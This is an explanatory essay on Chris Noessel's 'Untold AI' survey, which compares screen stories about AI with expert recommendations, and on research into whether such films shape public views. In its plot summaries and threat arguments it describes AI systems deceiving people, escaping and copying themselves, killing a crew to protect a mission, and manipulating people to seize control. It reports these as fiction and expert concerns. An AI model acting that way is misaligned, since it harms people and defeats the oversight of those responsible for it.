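# What science fiction overplays about AI, according to Chris Noessel's "Untold AI"

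## What did "Untold AI" compare, and how?

*Untold AI* (2018) is a series of blog posts in which the interaction designer Chris Noessel compared films and television shows about artificial intelligence with documents in which experts recommend what to do about it. Noessel mainly wanted to find the expert advice that screen stories ignore. He also found popular screen themes that he could not connect to anything in the documents, and he called these "pure fiction".

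Noessel runs the blog Sci-fi interfaces, which is mostly about the controls and displays that fictional characters use, and he warned regular readers that a series on AI stories was a little off-topic. He worked for IBM at the time. Clearleft, the design company behind the retreat where the series began, listed him as head of design for IBM's travel and transportation industry. He disclosed his employer in the opening post, which includes an IBM product for reading medical scans among its examples of useful AI. In March 2026 Rosenfeld Media published his book *Designing Assistant Technology*, about designing AI that helps people without eroding their skills.

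### The workshop at Juvet

In September 2017 Andy Budd, one of Clearleft's founders, took a group of friends and colleagues to the Juvet hotel in the Norwegian fjords for three days. The hotel had been the location for *Ex Machina*, a film about a programmer and a captive robot, and in *Norwegian A.I. Retreat* (2017) Budd says this made AI the obvious subject. The twenty participants included designers, urbanists, writers and futurists. Afterwards they published a joint set of questions, the Juvet Agenda. In a post for Big Medium, *The Juvet Agenda* (2017), participant Josh Clark quotes the group's wish to step outside the engineering perspective that dominates the field.

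Participants proposed their own sessions, and eight people joined Noessel's, "AI Narratives". They wrote every screen AI they could think of on red sticky notes and grouped the notes by theme, while Noessel started a yellow set for dire warnings from the AI community. The group doubled its planned time but still ran out after sorting the red notes and barely starting the yellow ones. Noessel went home and redid both sets alone, at much greater length.

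Noessel began by sorting AI into three classes. Narrow AI, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner or a self-driving car, works in one domain and cannot apply what it learns to another. General AI, such as the ship's computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, thinks roughly as a person does and adapts to new domains. Super AI is orders of magnitude smarter than general AI. He doubted that any film had properly shown a super AI, since human characters keep outwitting it. He kept the classes separate because he thought each called for a different strategy. He thought narrow AI gets safer as it gets more intelligent, while general AI gets more dangerous. He used the scheme as a working vocabulary and acknowledged that it might prove too coarse.

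### The survey and its takeaways

Noessel took the titles from the sticky notes and added a Wikipedia list of AI films, plus a few more that the film database IMDb files under AI. The published list has 119 entries by a line count, and runs from Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) to releases of 2017. It covers both robots and disembodied software. Noessel left out mundane automation, such as the sliding doors in *Star Trek*, because he thought it carried almost no risk and taught nothing. He said he had also left out comedy, such as the Fembots of *Austin Powers*, because it is hard to tell which parts of a joke belong to the fictional world. The list does include two comedies, *Dark Star* and an episode of *Rick & Morty*. It has no video games. When a reader of the pure fiction post suggested *Detroit: Become Human*, Noessel replied that he lacked the expertise to cover games.

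Each entry stands for a whole story, however many AIs are in it. *Avengers: Age of Ultron* has a murderous AI and several friendly ones but gets a single entry, because Noessel thought an audience draws its lesson from the mixture. For long-running series, he admitted that he "had to cheat a little" and let the Daleks stand for *Doctor Who* and the android Data for *Star Trek: The Next Generation*.

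He then tagged each title with its takeaways. A takeaway is what an audience would reasonably infer from the show about AI in the real world, whatever the writer meant. In his post on the takeaways, Noessel imagines the writer behind *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a defence computer seizes power, objecting that only this one computer is a tyrant. He answers that viewers who see no other kind of AI in a story may fairly take that one as typical. By this reasoning *Demon Seed*, whose computer does horrible things to people, carries the takeaway "AI will be evil".

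Noessel applied an existing takeaway to a show when one fit, and otherwise wrote a new one. He drew "AI will need help learning" from the *Rick & Morty* episode in which an AI has to learn what counts as a reasonable way to carry out an order. A show could have several takeaways, whereas each sticky note at Juvet could go in only one group. Noessel also dropped groups from the workshop that didn't suggest a course of action, such as AIs that "used to be human". He ended with 35 takeaways. The most frequent was "AI will be useful servants", followed by "Evil will use AI for Evil" and "AI will seek to subjugate us".

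Noessel's stated question was what a show implies people should do about AI now, but most of his takeaways are forecasts of what AI will do. He turns these forecasts into advice later in *Untold AI*, when he compares the takeaways with the expert documents.

### The manifestos and their imperatives

Noessel used the word *manifesto* for any document or book that sets out what people should do about AI. He searched the web and books and chose nine. Three come from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks: *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter with a list of research priorities, and the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference the institute held in California in 2017. Two are books about machines that surpass human intelligence, *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom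 and *Smarter Than Us* by Stuart Armstrong. Another is the mission statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation, which also concerns such machines.

The remaining three cover broader or more immediate concerns. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures in 2008 and 2009. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a 2018 report on how criminals, governments and others might abuse AI. The last is the list of tenets of the Partnership on AI, an organisation that studies and develops best practices.

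Noessel drew single recommendations, which he called imperatives, from the nine manifestos. He tagged each imperative with the manifesto it came from and any others that contained something similar. He called the process "lossy compression" because it reduced several books and reports to one list of short sentences. The list includes funding AI research, keeping AI free from bias, banning autonomous weapons and managing the labour markets that AI disrupts, along with more exotic items such as avoiding "mind crimes" (inflicting suffering on simulated minds).

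### Matching the two lists

Before matching takeaways to imperatives, Noessel excluded some of each. He didn't expect films to show the imperative to create only beneficial intelligence, because stories can usefully illustrate dangers, or the one to have effective design tools, because design work is dull to watch. He dismissed takeaways that the Future of Life Institute had listed as myths about AI, and excluded two more. He thought "AI will be useful servants" was already part of what the manifestos hoped for, and "AI will be replicable, amplifying any of its problems" was more or less a given. Eight days later, however, he added the replicability theme to the pure fiction list.

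Noessel then tagged each remaining takeaway with every imperative it seemed related to. His example is "AI will seek to subjugate us". An AI that rules over people is doing something they do not want, so he linked the takeaway to the imperative that AI must be valid, which he defines as making sure that it "does not do what we don't want it to do". Such an AI also pursues goals that conflict with human ones, so he linked the takeaway to a second imperative, that the goals of general AI must be aligned with ours. AI researchers use the term misalignment for a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what people want from it. Because the takeaway was linked to these two expert concerns, it was not on the pure fiction list.

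After the tagging, formatting rules in the spreadsheet marked any takeaway or imperative that had no link. Noessel called the unlinked takeaways "pure fiction". By his count in June 2018, the films and shows in the survey had touched on 22 imperatives and missed 27.

Each takeaway either has a link to the expert documents or doesn't, and one link is enough. Noessel counted how many shows carry each takeaway, but he didn't compare those counts with how often or how urgently experts raise the same concern. Subjugation, for example, is the third most common of the 35 takeaways. Its links to validity and aligned goals show that experts worry about something related, but not whether third place is too high. A theme could fill half the films in the survey and still have a link if experts worried about it only slightly. *Untold AI* can therefore support the claim that science fiction overplays a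 theme only in the sense that the theme has no counterpart in the expert documents.

Some imperatives are also so broad that a match is easy to find. Read literally, the validity imperative covers almost any AI villain, including the simply evil AI that Noessel left unmatched, since an evil AI does what people do not want. He could reply that the manifestos are about how an AI comes to do harm, so a story that gives no cause has nothing for them to address. That distinction is reasonable, but it comes from his judgement about the stories, and the wording of the imperative does not require it. His awards for the ten shows most in line with the science were similarly generous. A show earned a point for each takeaway that matched an imperative and lost five for repeating a myth, and Noessel multiplied the total by its critics' rating on the website Rotten Tomatoes. *The Terminator* came eighth,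 and he credited it with showing how much safer people would have been if they could have switched the machines off.

### How far the method can be trusted

Noessel chose the titles, worded the takeaways, condensed the manifestos and drew the links himself, and no second reader repeated any of it to see whether the results would agree. He acknowledged this in *Untold AI*, writing that the tagging was "much more of a craft than a science" and that the imperatives rested on "just me and my interpretive skills". He put the spreadsheet online and invited the manifesto writers to correct him where he had misread them. Readers can therefore challenge any single link, but they can't tell how many links a different reader would have drawn.

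The survey gives every entry equal weight, which skews its counts. *Infinity Chamber*, a little-known film, counts as much as *Star Wars*, and all the seasons of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* count as much as one superhero film. Noessel observed that audiences have probably spent far longer thinking about Data's wish to be human than about Ultron's wish to destroy humanity, and a tally by screen time would come out differently. He said that his "hobbyist blog" lacked the resources for such a tally and that he was after a rough estimate anyway. Franchises, by contrast, get extra weight because each sequel has its own entry. *Black Mirror* has eight entries, *Star Wars* six, and *The Terminator* and *Transformers* five each, for a total of 24 of the 119, or about a fifth of the survey. Noessel acknowledged that the Terminator films were overweighted but did not correct for it. These biases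 affect any claim about how common a theme is, but not whether a takeaway has a match, since a single show is enough to put it on the list.

The choice of manifestos matters more, because it determines what counts as a match. Besides the three documents from the Future of Life Institute, the nine include two books and a mission statement about AI that outgrows human control. Bostrom and Armstrong were colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and MIRI published Armstrong's book. On its page, the Future of Life Institute recommends *Superintelligence*, several MIRI papers and the open letter, which was the institute's own initiative, according to its *AI FAQ* (2015). So at least six of the nine come from one circle with a particular interest in superintelligence. The imperatives also cover jobs, privacy and criminal justice. But a theme with no match in these nine documents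 might well have had one in a tenth, for instance one by philosophers of mind or by lawyers who study the status of machines.

The myth screen makes this dependence worse. Noessel relied on the Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* to decide which takeaways were myths. The same organisation therefore helped supply both the concerns that a theme could match and the grounds for discarding a theme before the matching began. Anything the institute considers a distraction was bound to do badly in a comparison with the institute's own recommendations. Noessel also did not list the takeaways he dismissed as myths, so it is hard to say how much the screen altered the result.

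In July 2018 Noessel published a poster of the whole analysis, with coloured lines connecting shows to takeaways, takeaways to imperatives, and imperatives to manifestos. For the poster he added Google's AI principles, which the company had published the month before, and the Juvet Agenda. He had at first left out the Agenda because he was one of its main contributors and wanted a more objective result. It had more connections than any other manifesto, and it made him realise that he needed a new takeaway and a matching imperative, both about AI bringing new models of governance. A fair number of films in the survey had the new takeaway, which he had missed when he first tagged them. The number of imperatives without a match rose from 27 to 29.

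## Which screen themes did Noessel call "pure fiction", and how common are they?

The pure fiction themes concern the character of AI, its place in society and its relation to human minds. Noessel wrote in his post that there were twelve, but he described only eleven. He grouped these by four reasons why experts might not be interested in them, which he called "educated guesses". He suggested that some themes don't matter yet because general AI is too far off, that others overlook that an AI will mostly be what people program it to be, that two are really about people, and that one is obvious.

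The table ranks each theme among all 35 takeaways by the number of shows that include it. The last column gives those shows' average critics' rating on Rotten Tomatoes.

| Theme | Noessel's reason | His example | Rank | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be "special" citizens | General AI is far off | *Westworld* | 5 | 58% |
| AI will be evil | AI will be what we program | *Tron* | 7 | 64% |
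| AI will spontaneously gain sentience or emotions | AI will be what we program | *Stealth* | 10 | 42% |
| AI will be regular citizens | General AI is far off | *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century* | 12 | 65% |
| AI will want to become human | AI will be what we program | *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.* | 17 | 69% |
| AI will learn to value life | AI will be what we program | *Chappie* | 18 | 40% |
| Copying human minds will have unintended effects | AI will be what we program | *Black Mirror*, "Be Right Back" | 21 | 57% |
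| AI will be replicable, amplifying any problems | It goes without saying | None | 27 | 21% |
| AI will be too human | AI will be what we program | *Dark Star* | 30 | 70% |
| Humans will willingly replicate themselves as AI | The story is about people | *Black Mirror*, "San Junipero" | 32 | 58% |
| AI will not be able to fool us | The story is about people | None | 35 | 96% |

Only three of the eleven "pure fiction" themes are in the top ten, and most are rare. In *Untold AI*, Noessel names twelve films with the sentience theme, which ranks tenth and appears in about one show in ten. Every theme ranked below it therefore appears in twelve shows or fewer. Only two shows, both comedies, have an AI that is too human, so each theme ranked below that one appears in at most two.

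The ratings are a weaker guide. Noessel compiled them "on a lark" and warned filmmakers that a premise near the bottom has the odds against it. Pure fiction themes have the three lowest averages of the 34 themes he rated, but another pure fiction theme has the highest, 96%. That average comes from one or two shows, and he gave every episode of *Black Mirror* the rating of the whole series.

### AI that is simply evil

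In these stories the machine is evil from the start, with no explanation. Noessel's example is the master computer in *Tron*, a 1982 film set largely inside a computer system. He argues that people program AI rather than finding it like a genie in a bottle, so if an AI turns out evil, there will be a reason. He suggests trolls as one possibility. He thinks a story should establish the reason so that people can avoid the same result.

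In *Untold AI*, he also explains that filmmakers like this villain because they can use it without condemning a nation or ideology, and audiences can hate it without guilt. He contrasts the Cylons, the robot enemies in *Battlestar Galactica*, with Communists.

Noessel objects to stories that give no cause for an AI's malice. He does not argue that AI will be harmless, or that nobody could build a malicious one. His criticism would not apply to a film about a company that trains a cruel AI for profit.

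### AI that suddenly gains feelings

Noessel calls spontaneous sentience "a stupid trope" and finds its popularity troubling. He jokes about a computer that takes an interest in its owner's love life after champagne spills on the keyboard, which is roughly the plot of *Electric Dreams* (1984). His main example is *Stealth* (2005), in which a robotic fighter jet starts to disobey orders after lightning strikes it.

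Noessel expects programmers to build AI that evolves, and he thinks such an AI could gradually develop something resembling emotions, as in *Ex Machina*. But he rejects the idea that an accident could produce feelings in a machine that nobody designed to develop them.

Some of the films he tagged don't fit this criticism well. In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*, an old space probe becomes conscious after gathering immense knowledge on a long journey. The film is vague about how this happens, but gathering knowledge is a much more plausible cause than spilled champagne.

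Noessel calculated the ratings by averaging the films' scores. Of the same twelve films, *Hide and Seek* and *Enthiran* had no score, so he left them out. The other ten range from 13% for *Stealth* to 75% for *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Their average is 43%, although Noessel reports 42%. Without *Age of Ultron* it would be about 39%.

### AI that wants to become human

Noessel accepts that a general AI could have good reasons to pass as human, such as deceiving people or escaping persecution. Its makers might also program it to understand people so that it could work out what they want. But he sees little sense in an AI that wants to be human for its own sake, and gives the example of Aida, an android in *Agents of S.H.I.E.L.D.* who makes herself a human body.

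He is gentler about this theme because he thinks it works well as a storytelling device. A character who doesn't understand ordinary life, such as Data in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, lets the writer explore what it means to be human. A researcher who studied more than 50 AI films makes the related observation in The Conversation (2024) that audiences sometimes pity AI characters who long for human acceptance and will never get it. Noessel advises treating the theme as a storytelling device, not as a forecast.

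### AI that learns to value life

Noessel considers this theme the worst of all, though also the most comforting. In his summary, an AI may start out evil or indifferent, but people are so lovable that it comes to care about them anyway. His example is *Chappie* (2015), in which a gang raises a police robot. Experts do want an AI's goals to match human goals, he writes, but people will have to program that from the start, and a hostile AI will not learn it by watching them.

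The theme is comforting because it makes precautions seem unnecessary, but Noessel's reply goes further than it needs to. "AI will need help learning" is the 11th most common takeaway, and he did not put it on the pure fiction list. His imperatives also include giving AI "inductive" goals and models, so that it can infer things from a few facts without fixed rules. He therefore accepted that an AI could learn a good deal about how to behave. His case against *Chappie* is stronger as an objection to relying on luck than as a claim that programmers must write in every value beforehand.

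### Citizens, copies and impostors

The two citizenship themes concern the legal and moral status of AI. In *Buck Rogers in the 25th Century*, the robot Twiki and the computer Doctor Theopolis are more or less ordinary members of society. The robots in *Westworld* are "special" citizens, Noessel's term for AIs that are servants, lack legal personhood or have artificial limits on their abilities. He thinks these stories raise good questions and can help people reason about present-day morality. He left the themes unmatched because the consensus he cites was that general AI was still a long way off.

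The list's most common theme is also its least secure. Noessel concedes that calls for a robust ethics of AI "somewhat" cover the questions. His own imperatives include a broad dialogue about machine ethics, which he recorded as one that no show touched on. If he had linked the theme to even one imperative, it would not be on the list.

Two themes involve copies of human minds. In "Be Right Back", a woman gets an artificial version of her dead partner. Noessel agrees that copying a mind is one possible route to general AI and that a flawed copy could repeat its flaws, but he says most computer scientists favor other routes. In "San Junipero", people live on in a simulation after death. He finds the ethics interesting but sees nothing in the theme for scientists to worry about.

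Noessel expects designers would simply fix the awkward personality of an AI that is too human. Experts worry more about an AI too alien to care about human welfare.

"AI will not be able to fool us" is the claim that people will always be able to tell a machine from a person. Noessel calls this narcissism, arguing that people already fall for fakes and that the fakes will improve. Filmmakers mostly agree with him, since "AI will deceive us" is the fourth most common takeaway and "AI will not be able to fool us" is the least common.

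The label "pure fiction" doesn't fit the replicability theme well. Noessel says it is "kind of true" that an escaped AI could copy itself, making it hard to destroy. He considers this a secondary concern because copies of a beneficial AI would do no harm.

### Where robot uprisings stand

Stories of rebellion are common in the survey. The third most common takeaway is that AI will seek to subjugate people, the sixth is that it will seek liberation from servitude or constraints, and the 14th is that it will seek to eliminate humans. None of these is among the eleven pure fiction themes. Noessel links subjugation to the expert worry about AI whose goals conflict with human ones, which a story about a machine taking power can illustrate.

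Noessel faults the motive, complaining that the AI villain is "often wrong for no reason or a silly reason", such as inherent evil or a human desire for revenge. He names *I, Robot*, *Demon Seed* and the *Matrix* films as stories with AI villains. An uprising can therefore be realistic in his terms if the story gives the machine a plausible route to it.

His top ten shows support this. *Person of Interest*, a series about two rival surveillance AIs, came first. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* came third, although its computer forces humanity to obey. Noessel praised it for showing an AI that holds firmly to its goals. *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL kills most of the crew to protect the mission, came fourth.

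*The Terminator*, in eighth place, is harder to explain. Noessel gave it the lowest possible score for tone because its AI is evil and nothing balances it. Under his scoring, a show with a single myth needed at least six matches to finish above zero. Besides the lesson about switching machines off, he credited *The Terminator* only with showing the value of making human welfare a permanent part of an AI's goals. The most likely explanation is that he did not penalise simple evil as a myth, even though he thought films should stop showing it.

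### The Future of Life Institute's case against evil robots

Noessel's position on evil machines is close to that of the Future of Life Institute, which supplied his list of myths. The institute describes a typical news story that reports Stephen Hawking's warning about the rise of robots and shows a picture of an armed, evil-looking machine. It finds three misconceptions in such stories, about consciousness, evil and robots.

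The institute argues that consciousness does not affect the danger. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian does the same damage whether or not it feels anything. An AI also doesn't need malice to do harm, just as people generally don't hate ants but will still build a hydroelectric dam on top of an anthill. A superintelligent AI would by definition be very good at achieving its goals, so it could do great harm if those goals conflicted with human ones.

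The institute argues that machines can have goals in the sense that matters to the people they endanger, just as a heat-seeking missile has the goal of hitting its target. Even without a robot body, an AI with an internet connection could outsmart financial markets and pay or manipulate people to act for it. Humans control tigers because they are smarter, so a machine smarter than humans might be able to control humans.

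Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures program, makes the stronger claim in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that actual AI systems "have no malevolence" and no human intent. She recalls that every early article about the institute's work on AI risk had a Terminator in it.

The ant example shows that an AI could be dangerous without malice, but it doesn't rule out a malicious one. The institute argues only that the danger does not depend on consciousness, which leaves open whether a machine could become conscious. Its case therefore supports Noessel's complaint about unexplained evil much better than his complaint about sudden feelings. It doesn't directly address AI that wants to become human.

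At the end of his post, Noessel adds three of the institute's myths that films may spread: that robots are the main concern, that AI can't control humans, and that machines can't have goals. He answers the last by pointing out that even a thermostat has a goal. He puts the share of surveyed shows with robots at about 74% in the pure fiction post but at 84% in an earlier post on tone. He also reports in the earlier post that 42% of shows have a virtual AI and 16% have both. Since 74 plus 42 minus 16 is 100, the lower figure is almost certainly right.

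### How the themes changed over time

To measure tone, Noessel scored each show from −2, very negative about AI, to +2, very positive. *Star Trek: The Next Generation* got +2 because of Data, and the *Transformers* films got 0 because their good and bad robots cancel out. The average began very low with *Metropolis*, rose with the friendly robots of the 1950s and ended slightly below neutral in 2017. The early swings mean little, since the survey has at most one show a year until 1977. Noessel admitted in *Untold AI* that he could not explain why his trend line ended just above zero when the average ended just below it.

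Noessel's dates for evil AI are inconsistent. In his pure fiction post, he places it "especially" between 1965 and 1985. In his post on trends, he describes the 1960s to 1980s as a time of fears about authoritarian technology and puts "plain old evil AI" between the 1980s and 2005. The difference may come from films about tyrannical computers, which could fit either theme. In both posts, he says evil AI has faded as a theme, except in the *Terminator* series. He adds that inherently evil AI was never the dominant way to portray the technology.

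He also thought that filmmakers had stopped using accidental sentience by about 2005 to 2013. His own list makes that doubtful, since five of its twelve films date from 2005 or later, and *Age of Ultron* came out in 2015. The theme's share of AI films may still have fallen, because studios released many more AI films in those years.

### What other film surveys found

The researcher writing in The Conversation found more continuity than Noessel did. The fear that AI will rebel and overpower people persisted, though its setting changed from the Cold War in the 1950s to video games in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Sympathetic machines, such as the robot in *WALL-E*, have become more common in recent decades. These findings are compatible with Noessel's, since stories about AI rebellion can stay popular while stories about AI that is evil for no given reason decline.

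In *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025) used software to group passages with similar vocabulary from plot synopses of 113 AI films. The largest of the six groups, "antagonist", made up 27% of the text that the software could classify. "Support", in which AI helps people, made up 22%. These are shares of text, and a few franchises strongly influence them. *Terminator* films supply much of the antagonist group, whose typical words include "shoot", "gun" and "door", and *Star Wars* films supply much of the support group.

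A third group in the study, "relationship", at 17%, comes closest to Noessel's complaint. It includes *Blade Runner* and *Morgan*, and Peiro and colleagues write that such films deal with why people developed the AI, while others present an enemy without a past. Stories that explain their machines thus take up less of the synopses than stories about fighting them. But the software sorted words, not motives, so the 27% isn't a count of villains who are evil for no reason.

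Noessel regretted the decline of "Evil will use AI for Evil" over the decades, but human villains may now be becoming more common. Chow (2026), in *How Movies About Tech Turned Dystopian*, reports many films about tech villains.

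## Do these stories mislead the public about AI risk?

Noessel thinks these stories do mislead the public about AI risk. Presenting his study at a conference in 2020, he said that most people "know" AI through science fiction. He reasons that stories which repeat the same ideas set people's expectations of the technology, and that these expectations affect "public attitudes, conversations, behaviors at work, and votes" (*Untold AI*). He was scheduled to speak on the same theme at UXLx, a design conference, in 2023, including how AI on screen might affect people's votes on AI policy (UXLx, *Chris Noessel*).

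In his Sci-fi interfaces post on neglected expert advice, Noessel writes that bad storytelling could make people complacent and therefore easy victims for ill-intentioned people and machines. It could also frighten them into a "Luddite mob" that fights all development and loses its benefits. He worries most about misinformed legislators, who could encourage exactly the wrong thing. He also sketches a plot for each outcome. In one, a hit show about stupid robot blunders makes the risks seem laughable while an AI takes control. In the other, a politician wins support by vilifying AI and ends its public funding, and corporate and military AI grows in secret until it takes over.

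Among the pure fiction themes, a machine that learns to love people encourages complacency, while one that is evil from the start encourages panic. Some of these effects could cancel out, even if Noessel is right about how stories work.

*Untold AI* cannot settle whether these stories mislead the public, because Noessel studied what is on screen and did not ask viewers what they had inferred from a film or whether it had changed their minds.

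### Why the stories persist, and what Noessel would do about it

Noessel's explanation is mostly practical. Building an AI is slow and repetitive, and the result often looks wrong until just before the end, so films reduce the work to a montage. Stories about monitoring an AI have to explain both the AI and the monitor, which slows the plot. An evil machine is a convenient villain because it offends no nation, although Noessel notes that it needs a bigger effects budget. A robot that looks human is cheap to film because an actor can play it and a few lines of dialogue can establish that the character is a robot.

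He also describes a stalemate between producers and audiences. Most viewers understand AI only vaguely, so a computer that becomes conscious after a champagne spill, as in *Electric Dreams*, may seem as plausible to them as one that tricks people into helping it escape. Producers pay for scripts they expect to succeed, so they have little reason to reject a silly premise that audiences accept. Audiences, in turn, learn about AI partly from films. Noessel thinks the main way out is for viewers to become better informed. They might then reject *Electric Dreams* and take *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an operating system, as a serious warning.

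In his pure fiction post, Noessel recommends that people stop telling these stories or at least teach audiences to recognise them for what they are. He wants filmmakers to take their influence on opinion seriously, though he says he does not want propaganda, and he offers them nineteen ideas to start with. If producers will change only after audiences do, as he suggests, then appealing to filmmakers is unlikely to achieve much, and teaching audiences is more likely to work.

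The Future of Life Institute has tried appealing to writers. According to Scientific American, it runs a Worldbuilding Competition, in which teams imagine futures with friendly AI, and supports a scriptwriting contest with the organisation Hollywood, Health & Society. One winning script is about a rare murder that disturbs a town where AI serves all residents equally. These contests reward hopeful stories, which is not quite what Noessel asked for. Hopeful stories can also mislead, as his complaint about *Chappie* shows.

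### Do people get their ideas about AI from films?

In a German survey by the Allensbach Institute, 76% of people aged 16 and over named the Terminator when asked which AI they knew from films, books or comics, according to Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* expected familiarity with fictional AI to shape opinion, and thought the public would probably associate AI with a robot uprising.

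For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. When asked where they got their information about AI, 560 named entertainment, 572 the news and 475 social sources, and respondents could name more than one. Fewer than half named entertainment, so Noessel's "most people" looks too strong, though people may not notice how much they have picked up from films.

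Many respondents associated AI with screen robots, 647 with helpful ones and 527 with killer ones. But only 228 (19%) said AI could take over the world, and only 87 (7%) said it could feel emotion. Noessel was especially troubled by stories in which machines suddenly gain feelings, but decades of such films had apparently persuaded few people. However, the question was about what AI can do, so some respondents who expect future machines to have feelings may not have said so.

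Respondents also found some portrayals of AI more realistic than others. About 57% called the AI in *Black Mirror* realistic, 54% said the same of *Her*, and 51% said so of *I, Robot*, which Noessel criticised for its villain's motives. Only 35% called the AI in the *Terminator* films realistic.

Nader and colleagues found that people who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that it could take over the world. They were more likely to think that it could replace human jobs, by a factor of 1.39, but the factor was about the same (1.45) for people who got information from the news.

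Whether people found screen AI realistic made more difference. Of those who did, 24% thought that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who found it unrealistic. The researchers report this as a statistically significant ratio of 1.3. The difference is not significant in a standard test of these two groups alone (p is about 0.19), so their test may also have included people with no opinion on realism. The link with optimism was much stronger. People who found screen AI realistic had 2.8 times the odds of being optimistic about the future of AI.

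All these results are correlations. A convincing film may change what people expect of AI, but people who already expect powerful AI may also find such films more convincing. Scientific American nevertheless cites a University of Texas at Austin opinion study, evidently this one, as showing that entertainment "strongly shapes" perceptions of AI.

### What experiments have found

An experiment can separate these explanations. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one on autonomous weapons, published in 2018 and summarised on the website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons and about which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, as a reminder of what they had watched. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons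 "killer robots" changed people's answers. Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

By contrast, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, though their summary gives no figure. The link with viewing is again a correlation, since the researchers didn't assign people to watch more or less science fiction. The effect of asking about films first is better evidence of a cause, but it may only show that thinking about films brings out an opinion that fans already hold.

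Even if films did make fans oppose autonomous weapons, they did not mislead those fans by Noessel's standard, because a ban on such weapons is one of the expert recommendations on his list.

The lack of an effect on everyone else is also limited evidence, because most adults had come across killer robots in popular culture long before the survey. Films could already have shaped their opinions, leaving a reminder with nothing to add. But when the researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

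In a thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev tested different ways of presenting AI, including as a Pandora's box. The choice of presentation somewhat affected positive emotions but had no discernible effect on opinions. In their open answers, participants still drew on the threatening computers and killer robots of entertainment. Films may therefore give people images for talking about AI without determining their opinions of it.

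Other experiments show that fiction can change minds. The psychologist Markus Appel and co-authors showed participants either a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role or a control film. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer, though not necessarily more accurate, understanding of humanoid robots. In the three experiments of *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce political trust, contrary to the conventional wisdom. The 2018 experiments were not about AI, but they suggest that critics who are right that fiction affects people may still be mistaken about what those effects are.

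To test Noessel's argument directly, researchers would show one group a film about an evil or suddenly conscious AI and another group an unrelated film, then ask both groups some weeks later how they think AI could go wrong. None of these studies did that, so there is little evidence that pure fiction themes mislead people about AI.

### How worried people are

Concern about AI can also come from non-fiction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. This audience had chosen to attend and was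 already very worried, so a talk might affect the general public differently.

Polls since 2023 have found that many members of the public also worry that AI could threaten human survival, so general complacency about that danger is unlikely. But these polls do not show why people are worried. Films, news reports, experts' warnings and people's own use of AI could all contribute.

They also don't show that anyone is mistaken, because several of Noessel's manifestos express the same concern. A poll could get closer to his question by asking how people expect the danger to arise. Someone who fears a machine that simply hates people has accepted a pure fiction theme, while someone who fears a very capable machine with the wrong goal agrees with the experts.

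### The Terminator in the news

Film images also reach the public through journalists. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute recalled that every early article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. Young and Carpenter noticed similar pictures in coverage of a proposed United Nations treaty on autonomous weapons. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, quoted by the Estonian security think tank ICDS (2018), was "continually struck" by the Terminator films' influence on that debate. He wondered whether people would fear such weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

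Carpenter's research gives some reason for doubt. In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter reports that the term "killer robots" seems to affect media coverage of the campaign for a ban but does not change public support for one. Carpenter concludes that campaigners are channelling a concern people already have. Dramatic images may therefore influence editors' choice of stories more than readers' opinions.

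The images could still mislead readers about the danger by suggesting that it lies in robots and malice. But newspaper editors choose these images, and better scripts for new films would not stop them from reusing pictures from *The Terminator* (1984).

Some writers blame films for much more. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024), in *Are the robots taking over?*, write that stories like *I, Robot* have fuelled "mass hysteria" about a robot doomsday. As evidence they cite the almost 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But the number of signatures doesn't show whether films influenced the people who signed. The letter also came from the Future of Life Institute, which has tried hard to get the Terminator out of the discussion.

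### The objection that science fiction is not a forecast

Hermann (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, objects to judging science fiction by its accuracy at all. She argues that it tells human dramas to a human audience, and that the drama determines what the AI is like. If the plot needs a robot that people mistake for a person, a human actor has to play it, and the robot then seems to have human feelings. The AI often stands for a human problem. Data in *Star Trek* represents the struggle for acceptance as an equal, and all-powerful computers such as Colossus represent dictatorship and the helplessness of individuals.

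Hermann agrees with Noessel that people who take such stories literally can get a distorted idea of AI. She quotes a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called popular depictions of AI "light-years away" from reality. Her 2024 opinion piece, *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, also discusses how archetypes from popular culture shape the general perception of AI. But she places the duty to be accurate on science communication, not on fiction. She criticises a documentary about machine consciousness in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to escape from a laboratory. She argues that *Ex Machina* may use that plot because it is a drama, but a film that sets out to inform people should not.

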